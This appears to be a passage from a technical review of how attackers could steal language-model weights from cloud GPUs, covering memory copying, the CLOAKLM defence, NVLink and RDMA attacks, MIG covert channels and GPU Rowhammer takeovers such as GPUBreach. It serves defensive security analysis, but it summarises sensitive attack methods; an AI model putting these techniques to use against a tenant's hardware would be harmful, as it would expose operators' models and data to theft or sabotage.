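Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues recorded a language model from a physical link. Recording one seems to require mainly equipment and access, which a well-funded attacker with help inside the data centre might have. A tenant that sends weights over an unencrypted PCIe link should therefore assume that such an attacker could record them, even though the published demonstration is small and old.

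### Reading GPU memory from its own host

Reading GPU memory through the link requires control of software on the host but no extra hardware. A GPU has copy engines, circuits that move large amounts of data between its memory and the host's, and the driver controls what they copy. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, added a function to NVIDIA's official driver that let them copy any part of a GPU's memory to a file on the host.

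Zhang and colleagues copied the memory to learn how GPUs translate the addresses that programs use into physical locations. They then used this knowledge to build an attack, a covert channel between MIG partitions of one GPU. To copy the memory, they needed enough control over the host to install a modified driver. An outsider would have to take over the tenant's VM or the hypervisor beneath it to gain similar control. An operator may already have it on a machine without confidential computing.

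Jain and colleagues cite this paper for a much stronger claim, which the memory copy it describes doesn't support. They write that another server, a "non-participating host", can copy a GPU's memory during idle moments on the PCIe link without running any code on the victim's host. But Zhang and colleagues ran their modified driver on the machine that contained the GPU. In an ordinary installation, another server has no PCIe connection to that GPU, so an attacker using one would first have to break into the GPU's host, perhaps over the management network.

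That would take the attack outside CLOAKLM's threat model, which trusts the host. Jain and colleagues argue that a modified driver is still compatible with a trusted host because it doesn't change the user-facing serving software. But they also list the GPU drivers among the components they trust, and a driver can't be both trusted and modified for an attack. The attack has therefore been demonstrated only from the GPU's own host, and the claim that another server could carry it out remains an assertion.

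### Rebuilding a model from a copy of memory

Jain and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' technique to copy the memory of a GPU that was serving a language model, then tried to rebuild the model. A raw copy contains the weights in unlabelled 2 MB pages, ordered by physical location. The attacker in this experiment knew the model's architecture and had one prompt with its correct answer. The researchers grouped neighbouring pages into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the rebuilt model gave the correct answer.

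In the unprotected case, this worked for models of up to 11 GB, in about eight hours. The 11 GB model contained 16 of Llama's layers, half as many as the smallest full model in the study, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A terabyte is about 90 times larger than 11 GB. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can reassemble substantial parts of a language model with a fairly crude search.

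CLOAKLM interferes with this in three ways. It loads the layers in random order, so their addresses no longer follow the order of the model. It scatters each layer's pages across GPU memory and can scatter them again while the service is running. It also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow copying and make recordings harder to interpret.

| Test | Unprotected | With CLOAKLM |
|---|---|---|
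| Address ranges that occupy neighbouring physical pages | 91–96% | About 2% |
| Model rebuilt from a memory copy in eight hours | Up to 11 GB | 64 MB already out of reach |
| Time to copy 48 GB from the GPU | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Accuracy of a classifier rebuilt in the emulated bus attack | About 0.9 | About 0.5 |

The second row is easy to explain. A 64 MB model occupies 32 pages, and if nothing indicates which page follows which, the number of possible orders is

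$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}.$$

No computer could try them all. Without protection, most pages are already next to the correct neighbour, and the attacker has only a few long segments to arrange.

The overhead for the tenant is low. Scattering the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in serving when they repeated it at most once every thousand model steps. The extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter model and 35 seconds to that of a 30-billion-parameter one. If the delay kept growing in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, unless its GPUs could load in parallel.

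#### The address map is in the same memory

However, an attacker may not have to guess the order. A GPU's page tables record the physical page behind every address a program uses. CLOAKLM scatters the weights by changing these tables, which are themselves in GPU memory. Zhang and colleagues found all the page tables in their copies of GPU memory, and could extract them efficiently because the tables have a regular structure. Lin and colleagues also report that NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables entirely in GPU memory.

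Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker gets the contents of memory without this map. But their own experiment starts from a full copy of the memory, which should include the map. An attacker with such a copy could look up where each page belongs and wouldn't need to try different orders.

The random order of the layers would survive this, because CLOAKLM changes the addresses that programs use as well as the physical pages behind them. The attacker would then have to arrange a few hundred complete blocks of weights for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far less work than arranging 8,000 loose pages. Zhang and colleagues studied GPUs older than the generation Jain and colleagues used, so somebody would need to confirm that the tables are equally easy to read on the newer GPUs. Until then, it seems unwise to rely on CLOAKLM against an attacker who can copy the whole memory. It should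 work better against someone who obtains only some of the pages and not the tables.

An attacker could also use public models to help sort pages, instead of trying whole orders against a known answer. Lin and colleagues copied about 16 GB of weights from a program sharing the same GPU in a minute and a half, then compared the mean, spread and other simple statistics of each layer with those of public models. This was enough to identify a model's family, even after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). They didn't try to rebuild a working model, and their method needed to know where each layer began. But a tenant that serves a fine-tuned version of an open model should expect an attacker to use the public version as a guide. A developer whose weights have no public relative is less exposed to this method.

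#### Added traffic and the emulated bus attack

The extra traffic slows copying by a factor of about eleven, so copying 250 GB from one GPU would take a little over 40 minutes. A service may keep the same weights in memory for days, so an attacker could still have time to finish. The slowdown gives the tenant or the operator more time to notice the copying, but this helps only if one of them is watching for it.

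The evidence on recording the link is weaker. Jain and colleagues didn't have a hardware recorder, so they logged the transfers inside PyTorch and used the log to generate the packets that a recorder would have captured. The target was a small neural network that sorts inputs into two classes, not a language model. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt network from about 90% to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

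This result depends on the attacker needing to know the order in which the layers arrive. Zhu and colleagues also used the commands that start each layer's program, which contain the address of its weights, and worked backwards from them. Shuffling changes the addresses, but the commands would contain the new ones. Jain and colleagues reply that current serving software records the whole sequence of GPU programs once and replays it, so the link no longer carries a separate command for each layer. The recorded sequence must still reach the GPU, presumably over the same link, and they didn't test whether an attacker could capture it on the way.

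Zhu and colleagues had considered similar defences. They thought that disguising the data would make their attack harder but not prevent it, and that an attacker could filter out fake traffic from another process because GPU commands identify the process they belong to. CLOAKLM's traffic may be harder to filter than the kind they had in mind, but this too needs testing on real hardware.

#### The test card

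Jain and colleagues describe their test card, the L40S, as having 46 GB of HBM, but NVIDIA's datasheet lists 48 GB of GDDR6, a cheaper kind of memory in separate chips around the processor. The datasheet also lists the card as supporting neither NVLink nor MIG (NVIDIA, 2023).

The type of memory probably makes little difference to how well the scattering hides the weights, since the driver arranges pages through page tables in either case. It matters more for the claim that scattering adds no overhead. The L40S reads its memory at 864 gigabytes per second, about a ninth of the speed of a GB300, so overhead too small to notice on the L40S could be noticeable on the GB300. The L40S also has no NVLink, so the experiments don't test CLOAKLM against one of the attackers it is meant to resist, a stranger's GPU on the same NVLink fabric.

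### What timing reveals

Even if another customer on the same server can't record the link or read anyone else's memory, it can still time its own transfers, which take longer when another device is busy. *USBSnoop* (2025) describes an earlier attack called Invisible Probe, which used an RDMA network card to create congestion on PCIe lanes that the card shared with a GPU. From the delays, the attackers inferred the architecture of the model running on the GPU, but they didn't obtain its weights.

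Song and colleagues showed in November 2026 that customers with separate GPUs can still affect each other's timings, because the GPUs may use the same memory controller on the host. Their attacker was an ordinary user with one GPU who repeatedly read their own buffer in host memory and timed the reads. The reads became slightly slower while a language model on another GPU was writing data to host memory. The length of each slow period correlated with the length of the model's answer, at 0.99 in the best conditions and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model's own output determined where the answer ended. For some models, it also revealed whether the model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter than normal answers.

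These results came from models that used offloading and so wrote to host memory continuously. On a more typical production setup that combined vLLM with LMCache, a program that stores the key-value cache outside the GPU, the attack did no better than chance. It also failed when requests came less than about a second apart, as they would on any busy service. Even with offloading, the full attack worked in only six of nine trials on the larger models. The timings changed when data left the GPU but hardly at all when data entered it, so they revealed almost nothing about the movement of the weights themselves.

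Song and colleagues also built a covert channel, in which a program on the victim's side cooperates by sending data in deliberate bursts. It carried 20 bits per second almost without error. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 12,000 years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only 13 seconds. An attacker with the key could decrypt any copy of the tenant's encrypted weight files. To steal the key this way, however, the attacker would first need to plant a program that could read it, and that program might well be able to send it out by a faster route.

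The IOMMU was part of the cause. When Song and colleagues switched it off, the signal disappeared, apparently because the extra delay came from the IOMMU looking up addresses in host memory. Switching it off is a bad fix, though, because every device could then reach all of the host's memory. Placing the two customers on different memory controllers works nearly as well. In one test, a victim on the same controller slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other controller slowed them by 0.3 nanoseconds. The operator decides where each customer's work runs, so a tenant that shares a server has to ask for this separation or rent the whole machine.

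## The network that joins accelerators

A tenant that rents a whole server doesn't share the host's memory or PCIe lanes with other customers, but its GPUs are still connected to a fabric that other customers' GPUs may also use.

NVLink and the RDMA network between racks mostly carry activations, so someone who only records the traffic will rarely see weights. But both let one machine request the contents of another's memory, so an outsider whose requests succeeded could get weights without waiting for the tenant to send them. The main protection against those requests is a set of rules that the operator configures.

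### How one GPU reads another's memory

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a program can use NVLink. It can copy a block of data from one GPU to another, read and write the other GPU's memory directly, or treat the memory of several GPUs as a single pool and let the system move data as needed. One GPU sends a short request, and the other returns the data in packets of up to 256 bytes on the NVLink versions studied. The CPU may start a copy, but the data doesn't pass through it.

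Early NVLink servers wired GPUs directly to one another, while newer ones connect every GPU to switch chips. NVIDIA (2019, last updated September 2026) describes the B300 server as having eight GPUs and two NVSwitches, with nine links from each GPU to each switch. This lets every GPU reach every other at full speed, so a server shared by several customers needs a way to isolate their GPUs from one another.

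### The Fabric Manager and its partitions

NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software sets up the GPUs and switches as one memory fabric. It can also divide the GPUs into partitions, within which they may reach each other's memory over NVLink.

NVIDIA recommends that shared servers run the Fabric Manager in a separate "service VM" that the operator controls, with the switches hidden from tenants. Before starting a tenant's VM on a current server, the hypervisor chooses a free partition and has the Fabric Manager activate it. The switches then block traffic to GPUs outside the partition. When the VM shuts down, the hypervisor has the Fabric Manager deactivate the partition and makes sure its GPUs are reset. On the newest switches, a second program called the NVLink Subnet Manager writes the routing tables, which determine where traffic can go.

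NVIDIA reasons that tenants can't be allowed to control the switches that isolate them from each other. This is sensible, but it means every tenant on a shared fabric depends on the operator's service VM.

Tenants also have some contact with the Fabric Manager. Since the H100 generation, GPUs in a tenant's VM have sent it special packets over NVLink, partly to request changes to the switch settings. A bug in how it handles these packets could let one customer interfere with another's partition. NVIDIA's guide doesn't report such a bug, but an attacker would have reason to look for one.

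The guide recommends that operators check the partitions whenever they activate or deactivate one, using a tool that reads the routing tables and lists the links between each pair of GPUs. The tool doesn't support the newer B200 or B300 servers, so their operators need another way to check.

Operators can also partition a rack such as the GB300 NVL72. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, the default partition lets all the GPUs in an NVLink domain communicate, and an administrator has to create any smaller ones. Each link and each GPU then belongs to only one partition. But NVIDIA says operators may not need partitions, because job-scheduling software and IMEX domains (groups of servers allowed to share GPU memory) often provide enough isolation. That may be enough for departments of one company, but a tenant that shares a rack with strangers should ask whether the operator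 has set up hardware partitions.

### NVBleed: leaks from shared links

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues looked for information leaks between users sharing NVLink connections. They tested a server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud instance with eight V100s. Both machines are several generations old and connect their GPUs directly, without NVSwitch.

The researchers found two sources of leakage. The first was timing. When two programs used a link at once, even a four-byte transfer by one could delay the other's by more than 10%. The second was a set of performance counters, which NVIDIA provides to help developers tune their programs. Some of these counted all the traffic on a link, including other users'.

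| Experiment | Attacker's position | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which of 18 programs is running | Another GPU in the same machine or VM | 98% with two GPUs; 85–91% with eight |
| Identify which of 50 3D characters a program is drawing | Another GPU in the same VM | 92%; 87% from timing alone |
| Identify the 3D character from a separate VM | A GPU wired to one of the victim's | 89% |
| Send data through a covert channel | Another GPU in the same machine or VM, with a cooperating sender | 71 kilobits per second, with 5% errors |

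The percentages in the first three rows are F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.

None of the experiments obtained weights. Ten of the 18 programs trained neural networks, mostly small or well-known older ones, and the attacker only had to recognize which program was running. The researchers left the task of finding the details of a network's layers to future work. The covert channel would need about three and a half years to send a terabyte of weights, though it could send a 256-bit encryption key in about four milliseconds. It also needs a sender and a receiver in the same machine or VM, so a tenant with a VM to itself is exposed only if an attacker has already broken in.

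The experiment with separate VMs matters more to such a tenant. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues rented one instance with four GPUs from Google and created two VMs inside it, with two GPUs each. The attacker's VM read the counters on one of its own GPUs, which had an idle link to one of the victim's. The counters changed in step with the victim's traffic, even though that traffic didn't use the link. The researchers set up the two VMs themselves, so they didn't show that Google would place two customers on linked GPUs.

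This attack needs the counters, because programs in separate VMs couldn't slow each other's transfers. NVIDIA released a driver update in 2019 that can restrict access to them, but a customer can usually install an older driver in its own VM. GPU-CC also disables the counters, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. But the attacker reads the counters on its own GPU, so this helps the tenant only if the neighbour's GPU is also in GPU-CC mode. Disabling the counters doesn't remove the timing leak between users of the same VM.

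It is unclear how much of this applies to current servers, because Zhang, Marquez and colleagues didn't test NVSwitch. With NVSwitch, each link connects one GPU to a switch, so tenants in different partitions share the switch but not a link. Someone would need to test whether the switch leaks similar information.

### Three forms of protection

Partitions restrict which GPUs can communicate, but they don't hide the traffic from someone who taps a link or controls the switches. NVIDIA's confidential computing addresses this differently in each hardware generation.

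On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server. NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. No other customer shares the fabric, so the remaining risk is mainly that someone taps the circuit board. Blackwell encrypts NVLink but Hopper does not, although Jain and colleagues describe it as encrypted on both.

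Protected PCIe has one advantage over the later Blackwell mode. The switches belong to the tenant's VM, and attestation covers their configuration as well as the GPUs'. According to NVIDIA's guide, a VM that receives its own switches normally runs the Fabric Manager too. The tenant then doesn't have to trust a copy run by the operator.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink with dedicated hardware. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encrypted link is nearly as fast as the unencrypted one. Owners of B200 servers had to wait for a driver release before they could use the feature. A confidential VM can have one, two, four or eight GPUs, and other customers can use the rest of the server. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, point out that this avoids having to give a whole server to one customer. But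 customers on the same server then share switches that the operator manages.

NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts its entire NVLink fabric. A tenant could then spread a model over far more than eight GPUs without sending unencrypted data between them. These accounts describe what NVIDIA designed the rack to do, and Yin and Wang tested only earlier hardware.

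| Arrangement | Protected group | NVLink traffic | What the tenant still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper with Protected PCIe | All 8 GPUs and 4 switches in a server | Unencrypted | Nobody tapping the board |
| Blackwell multi-GPU mode | 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs | Encrypted | The operator's Fabric Manager and routing tables |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted | The design working as NVIDIA describes |

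### Tests on a B300 server

Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential computing company Phala, had temporary access to a server with eight B300 GPUs. They believe theirs are the first public measurements of confidential VMs on a shared NVSwitch fabric.

The Fabric Manager offered 15 possible partitions: one of all eight GPUs, two of four GPUs, four of two GPUs and eight of a single GPU. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. In a two-GPU confidential VM, each GPU could reach the other's memory, and the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on. Data moved between the two GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times as fast as a single program could move data from the VM to a GPU.

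They also ran two tenants side by side, each with two GPUs. Each tenant saw only its own GPUs and had no access to the network cards that manage the switches. In an earlier test, two tenants with four GPUs each started side by side, and the GPUs in both passed attestation.

These results show that the partitions work in normal use. They are much weaker evidence that the partitions would stop an attacker, because Yin and Wang didn't try to break out of one. A tenant that can't see its neighbour's GPUs might still reach them by sending requests that the standard software never sends. The researchers measured the speed in a single run and didn't measure NVLink without encryption for comparison, so how much the encryption slows it remains unknown.

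The tests are also incomplete for large models. The trillion-parameter model from earlier needs at least four GPUs. The four-GPU VM started and reported a healthy fabric, but a software problem prevented the researchers from running a workload on it. The eight-GPU test was blocked by a bug that left the Fabric Manager using outdated records of the partitions. As far as Yin and Wang report, this bug caused errors and didn't expose anyone's data, but it shows that the Fabric Manager's records can be wrong without an attack.

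#### What the tenant could not verify

The tenant could check its VM, the GPUs and their confidential mode, and see which GPUs were linked and whether the fabric was healthy. It could not verify which version of the Fabric Manager was running, how the operator had configured it, or what the switches' routing tables contained. A dishonest operator could in principle show the tenant a healthy partition while routing its traffic elsewhere.

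The harm this could do to the weights depends on who can obtain the NVLink encryption keys. If only the tenant's VM and GPUs have them, a malicious Fabric Manager could block or divert traffic and measure its volume, but a GPU that received the diverted data couldn't decrypt it. The risk is much greater if the Fabric Manager can influence how the GPUs agree on keys, and Yin and Wang's tests don't show which is the case.

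They suggest running the Fabric Manager in a VM that tenants can attest, and having it sign the routing settings. Until that is in place, they advise providers to tell customers about the dependence. A tenant that takes all eight GPUs avoids sharing the fabric with other tenants, but on Blackwell the operator may still run the switches.

### RDMA between racks

Network cards handle memory requests between racks. A program first registers a region of memory with its card, which issues a key for remote access. The program gives the key and the memory address to its partner on another machine. The partner's card includes both in each request, and the first card checks them before reading or writing the memory. These requests bypass the first machine's CPU and operating system, so, as *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out, the operating system's access controls don't apply.

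These keys are weak secrets. RoCE, the version of RDMA that runs over Ethernet, has no encryption of its own, so anyone who can read the traffic can read the keys. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) warned that an attacker might also guess them, especially if a program registers a few large regions instead of many small ones. With the right key and address, the attacker could read or overwrite the whole region. The paper left building a real attack to future work.

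Operators also separate customers on the network. On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager assigns each port to one or more partitions. According to NVIDIA's manual for its management software, every port starts in a default partition with full membership, so operators have to change this to keep customers apart. On Ethernet, operators can give each customer a virtual network. If customers share a server, Juniper also recommends separating them in the software that assigns GPUs to jobs.

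#### ReDMArk and later work

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers could exploit weaknesses of this kind. It found that the protections in InfiniBand-based systems were insufficient against both attackers inside the network and attackers on machines connected to it. In a talk, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities and six implemented attacks. These included reading memory without authorization, impersonating one side of a connection to insert packets, and disrupting a service.

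Some of the weaknesses came from how applications used RDMA. For example, Rothenberger and colleagues list the practice of putting all of a program's connections in a single protection domain, the unit that determines which connections may use which memory. A client with one legitimate connection may then be able to reach memory meant for another client. Tenants can avoid this in their own software.

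The risk to model weights, which the research didn't study, depends on how a tenant uses RDMA. An unauthorized read could expose the whole model if the tenant registers the memory that holds the weights, perhaps so that new servers can copy them quickly. If the tenant registers only a small buffer for activations, the read will reveal only that buffer's contents.

Rothenberger and colleagues' tool could insert packets into RoCE connections but not InfiniBand ones. *NeVerMore* (2022) later inserted packets into both, and used the technique to attack storage systems that servers reach over RDMA. In 2025, *RoCE BALBOA* still described the keys and packet-number checks in RoCE as insufficient. The basic RoCE protocol therefore seems to have kept its main weaknesses, although an operator can add protections around it.

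#### Protecting the traffic

One option is to build encryption into the network cards. *sRDMA*, by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, proposes a protocol in which the cards encrypt RDMA traffic and verify who sent each request. Verification is important because encryption alone wouldn't stop a card from answering a forged request. The researchers built a version on programmable cards, but a tenant can use such a protocol only if the operator's cards support it.

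Confidential computing leaves most of this work to the tenant. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that devices can't read a confidential VM's private memory, only pages that the VM has marked as shared, which other software on the host can also read. To send weights through an ordinary network card, the tenant has to place them in shared pages, and should encrypt them first.

Encrypting weights in transit is quite practical, because the tenant sends them only occasionally. The tenant can send an encrypted file, then release the key once the receiving machine has passed attestation. Encrypting activations is harder, because GPUs exchange them for every token and any delay slows the service. The simplest solution is to keep each copy of the model within one protected group of GPUs, so that activations never cross the network between racks. This is possible even with Blackwell's eight-GPU limit.

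### Can a stranger's GPU read weights over NVLink?

Jain and colleagues argue that it could, but they cite *ReDMArk*, in which Rothenberger and colleagues attacked InfiniBand and RoCE, not NVLink. The newest NVSwitches do share part of their design with NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, mainly link management and routing. But many of the attacks in *ReDMArk* exploit RDMA keys, connections and network cards, and there is no reason to assume they would work on NVLink.

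NVBleed does concern NVLink, but it reveals traffic patterns, not memory contents. None of this work demonstrates a GPU reading another customer's memory over NVLink, so the claim remains unproven.

It is still plausible, because NVLink is designed to let one GPU read another's memory, and on a shared server the switches' routing tables are a main barrier between customers. If a table were wrong, a co-tenant with full control of its own VM and driver might be able to send requests to the tenant's GPUs. At the speed Yin and Wang measured, copying 250 GB would take half a second.

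Confidential computing adds further barriers. A Hopper GPU in single-GPU confidential mode has a firewall that blocks other GPUs on NVLink from its protected memory. Memory handles are references that let other programs use a piece of GPU memory, and NVIDIA prevents programs in confidential mode from passing them outside the trusted boundary. A tenant that doesn't use confidential computing has fewer protections against a mistake in the routing tables, so it has more reason to insist on its own NVLink domain.

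## Other customers on the same GPU or server

Partitions on the fabric are meant to isolate one customer's GPUs from another's, but some operators also let several customers share a single GPU or host. A co-tenant could then threaten the weights in four ways. It could infer facts about the model through a side channel such as timing. It could receive data through a covert channel from a program planted on the tenant's side. It could read data the tenant left in uncleared memory. Or it could break out of its isolation and take control of the GPU or the host.

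Side channels between customers sharing a GPU have revealed only hints about a model, such as which public model a customer is running. Covert channels could in principle carry weights, but researchers have sent only test data through them. Attacks that break memory isolation are much more serious. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues took over a shared GPU's memory and copied about 16 GB of another program's weights.

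### Ways to share a GPU

By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns. The Multi-Process Service (MPS) feature lets them run at the same time, but Zhang and colleagues warn operators not to use it for customers who distrust one another, because it lets their programs interfere with each other.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) shares a GPU between VMs. Each VM gets a fixed part of the GPU's memory, and the VMs take turns using the processor for a few milliseconds at a time. The best-known product is probably Microsoft's service based on the A10 GPU, which grew from five regions in 2022 to 48 in 2025, according to *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026).

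MIG separates customers more strictly. It splits a large data-centre GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own processor cores, cache, memory controllers and section of memory. The partitions run at the same time, and NVIDIA says each has a separate path through the whole memory system.

Customers who share a GPU serve small models because each gets only part of its memory. A virtual A10 usually has 4 to 12 GB, and a MIG partition has a fraction of the 80 GB on an H100.

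### The MIG covert channel

A GPU translates the addresses programs use into physical memory locations, and it saves time by keeping recent translations in caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). Zhang and colleagues found that MIG on the A30 and A100 didn't divide the last-level TLB, so all partitions shared it.

Ordinary programs rarely use this cache, because the smaller TLBs in front of it already cover 64 GB of memory. They therefore interfere little with signals sent through it. A sender in one partition can either evict the entries that a receiver in another partition relies on or leave them in place, and the receiver can detect which by timing its own memory accesses.

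Zhang and colleagues tested this on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service. They registered several accounts, got three of them onto one A100 and planted the sender in a program run by the account acting as the victim. The sender transmitted data at 31 kilobits per second, with about 0.2% of the bits wrong. Slowing it to 17 kilobits per second removed the errors. When the victim was also training a neural network, the top speed fell to 25 kilobits per second.

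The attacker must first get the sending code into the victim's program, perhaps by hiding it in a machine-learning library. As with the covert channel through host memory, the compromised program may have a faster way to send data out, so this channel matters mostly to tenants that block or monitor outgoing traffic.

Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had heard nothing more when they published a year later. They also built a defence that monitors the shared cache and floods it with noise when it detects unusual activity. The defence stopped the channel without slowing other customers, but it takes up a partition that the operator could otherwise rent out.

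*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA says it has closed this channel on Hopper, the generation after the A100. But the paper also describes another channel that works on both generations. It uses memory barriers, instructions that make a program finish some memory operations before it starts others. A barrier in one partition slightly delays certain reads in the others, even though MIG gives each partition its own share of the cache. On an H100, the barrier channel could carry at most 1.57 kilobits per second.

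The partitions also share the GPU's PCIe connection to the host. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues found that MIG divides the link's bandwidth dynamically, so one customer's transfers affect the speed of another's. They used this to build a covert channel between partitions. Under MPS, they could also signal through changes in the GPU's memory speed and the load on its video hardware.

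### How much a slow channel can carry

At 31 kilobits per second, a terabyte of weights would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{31{,}000 \text{ bits per second}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 8.2 \text{ years}.$$

The tenant would probably have replaced the model long before then. Smaller secrets take much less time:

| Data to send | At 31 kilobits per second | At 1.57 kilobits per second |
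|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 8 milliseconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 1-kilobyte description of a model's architecture | 0.26 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 10 GB of weights | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| 1 TB of weights | 8.2 years | 160 years |

A terabyte model doesn't fit on a MIG partition, so the eight-year case wouldn't arise. The 10 GB row is more realistic, and a month is short enough to worry about. An attacker with senders in ten copies of the same model could have each one send a different tenth and finish in three days. The attacker would need to compromise all ten copies and share a GPU with each, which would be difficult. Still, the channel may be fast enough to matter to the owner of a small, valuable model.

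For larger models, the main danger is again theft of the key to the encrypted weight files. A tenant can make the key harder to steal by keeping it out of the serving program and deleting it from memory once the weights have loaded.

### What a neighbour can learn from timing

Gu, Levine and colleagues also used memory barriers as a side channel, which needs no planted program. On Hopper GPUs, a barrier occurs each time the victim starts a kernel, a function that runs on the GPU. Language models start kernels constantly. GPT-Neo, a small public model with 1.3 billion parameters, started about 19,000 during a single test. The rhythm of these starts differs between models, and a neighbour can detect it by timing its own reads.

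The researchers recorded 20 public language models on an H100, 300 times each, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It achieved an F1 score of 94%. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they could also work out the exact number of tokens in 97% of cases.

None of this revealed any weights. The classifier could identify only models whose recordings it had been trained on, so the attacker must be able to run those models beforehand. The attack is therefore useful for identifying which public model a company uses, but much less useful against a developer whose model nobody else can run.

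The experiments assumed that the victim handled one request at a time. Busy services process many requests together, which makes it hard to match an answer's length to a particular request. Gu, Levine and colleagues note that such services are also less likely to use MIG. The side channel didn't work on the older A30 and A100, because starting a kernel on those GPUs doesn't trigger a barrier.

NVIDIA says that MIG can be used to run several confidential VMs on one GPU, and that confidential computing mitigates cache attacks. Gu, Levine and colleagues couldn't test the mitigation because NVIDIA hadn't yet released a driver that supported MIG and confidential computing together. Until someone tests it, a tenant has little reason to assume that turning on confidential computing would remove this leak.

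The tenant can defend itself either by renting a second partition on the same GPU and using it to create random barriers, or by combining its work into fewer, longer kernels. The second partition has a fairly high rental cost, and combining kernels takes a fair amount of engineering work.

#### Virtual GPUs

Because vGPU customers take turns, an attacker can't watch a victim's work as it happens, but Jin and colleagues found that the TLBs keep traces of it between turns. Their attacker filled a TLB with its own entries, waited for the victim's turn to end and checked which of those entries were gone.

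In one test on an A10, the attacker detected hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2. In another, it identified the web pages someone was viewing on a virtual desktop with up to 91% accuracy. Jin and colleagues didn't attack a language model, so their results show that virtual GPUs leak information between customers, but not how much an attacker could learn about a model.

The attacker must share a physical GPU with the victim but needs no special privileges. Noise from other customers may be lower than on shared CPUs, since operators put fewer customers on each GPU. NVIDIA could stop the leak by clearing the TLBs at the end of every turn, but Jin and colleagues expect this to be too slow for commercial use. NVIDIA decided the issue wasn't a bug, though it said newer GPUs would isolate TLBs better.

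### Leftover data

When a program finishes, its data stays in memory until something overwrites it. Earlier researchers recovered web pages and the outputs of machine-learning models from GPUs this way. NVIDIA's software now clears GPU memory when a program releases it, as Lin and colleagues observed in their *GPUBreach* experiments.

Clearing memory removes the data but can reveal where it was stored. With full access to the GPU's memory already, Lin and colleagues filled the free space with a known pattern and looked for areas that had since turned to zeros. Another program had briefly stored its encryption keys there. By watching those areas during later runs, the researchers captured a complete private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

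The best-known recent case of leftover data involved a different part of the GPU, the local memory, which is small and fast, sits beside the processor cores and holds intermediate results. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, a program could read what the previous program had left there. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

Sorensen and Khlaaf used the flaw to reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model on the same machine. On one AMD graphics card, each question to a 7-billion-parameter model leaked about 181 MB. They were not trying to recover the model's weights, which anyone could download. Some of the leaked data may come from weights passing through local memory, but reassembling a secret model from such fragments would be harder than reconstructing a conversation.

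Apple fixed the flaw in its newer chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination released patches. AMD announced an optional mode that clears local memory between programs and prevents them from running side by side. A tenant sharing an older AMD GPU should check that the operator has turned this mode on.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer can let a co-tenant with ordinary access to a GPU take control of it. The attacker repeatedly accesses one row of memory, which drains electrical charge from neighbouring rows and flips bits in them. Researchers had known about this in CPU memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU.

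*GPUHammer* flipped bits in another user's model but didn't read the weights. The attack reduced the model's accuracy by up to 80%, according to The Hacker News. Four attacks published in 2026 went further by changing the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use.

| Attack | GPUs on which bits flipped | Error correction | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* (2025) | RTX A6000 | Off | Damage to another user's model |
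| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | Off | Access to GPU and host memory, with the IOMMU off |
| *GPUBreach* (2026) | RTX A6000 | Off | Access to all GPU memory; control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| *GPUThor* (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | On for the takeover of an A6000 | Access to GPU memory; control of the host |

In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues first searched the memory for bits that would flip. They found 34 in six sections of the chip, nine of which were suitable for the attack. The search averaged about three hours per suitable bit, and the takeover then took less than 20 seconds.

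The attacker could now read anything in the GPU's memory, including the weights of any model running there. A complete copy contains everything needed to rebuild the model. Lin and colleagues copied 16 GB about 46,000 times faster than the MIG covert channel could have carried it. The attacker could also sabotage the victim's work. Changing one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%.

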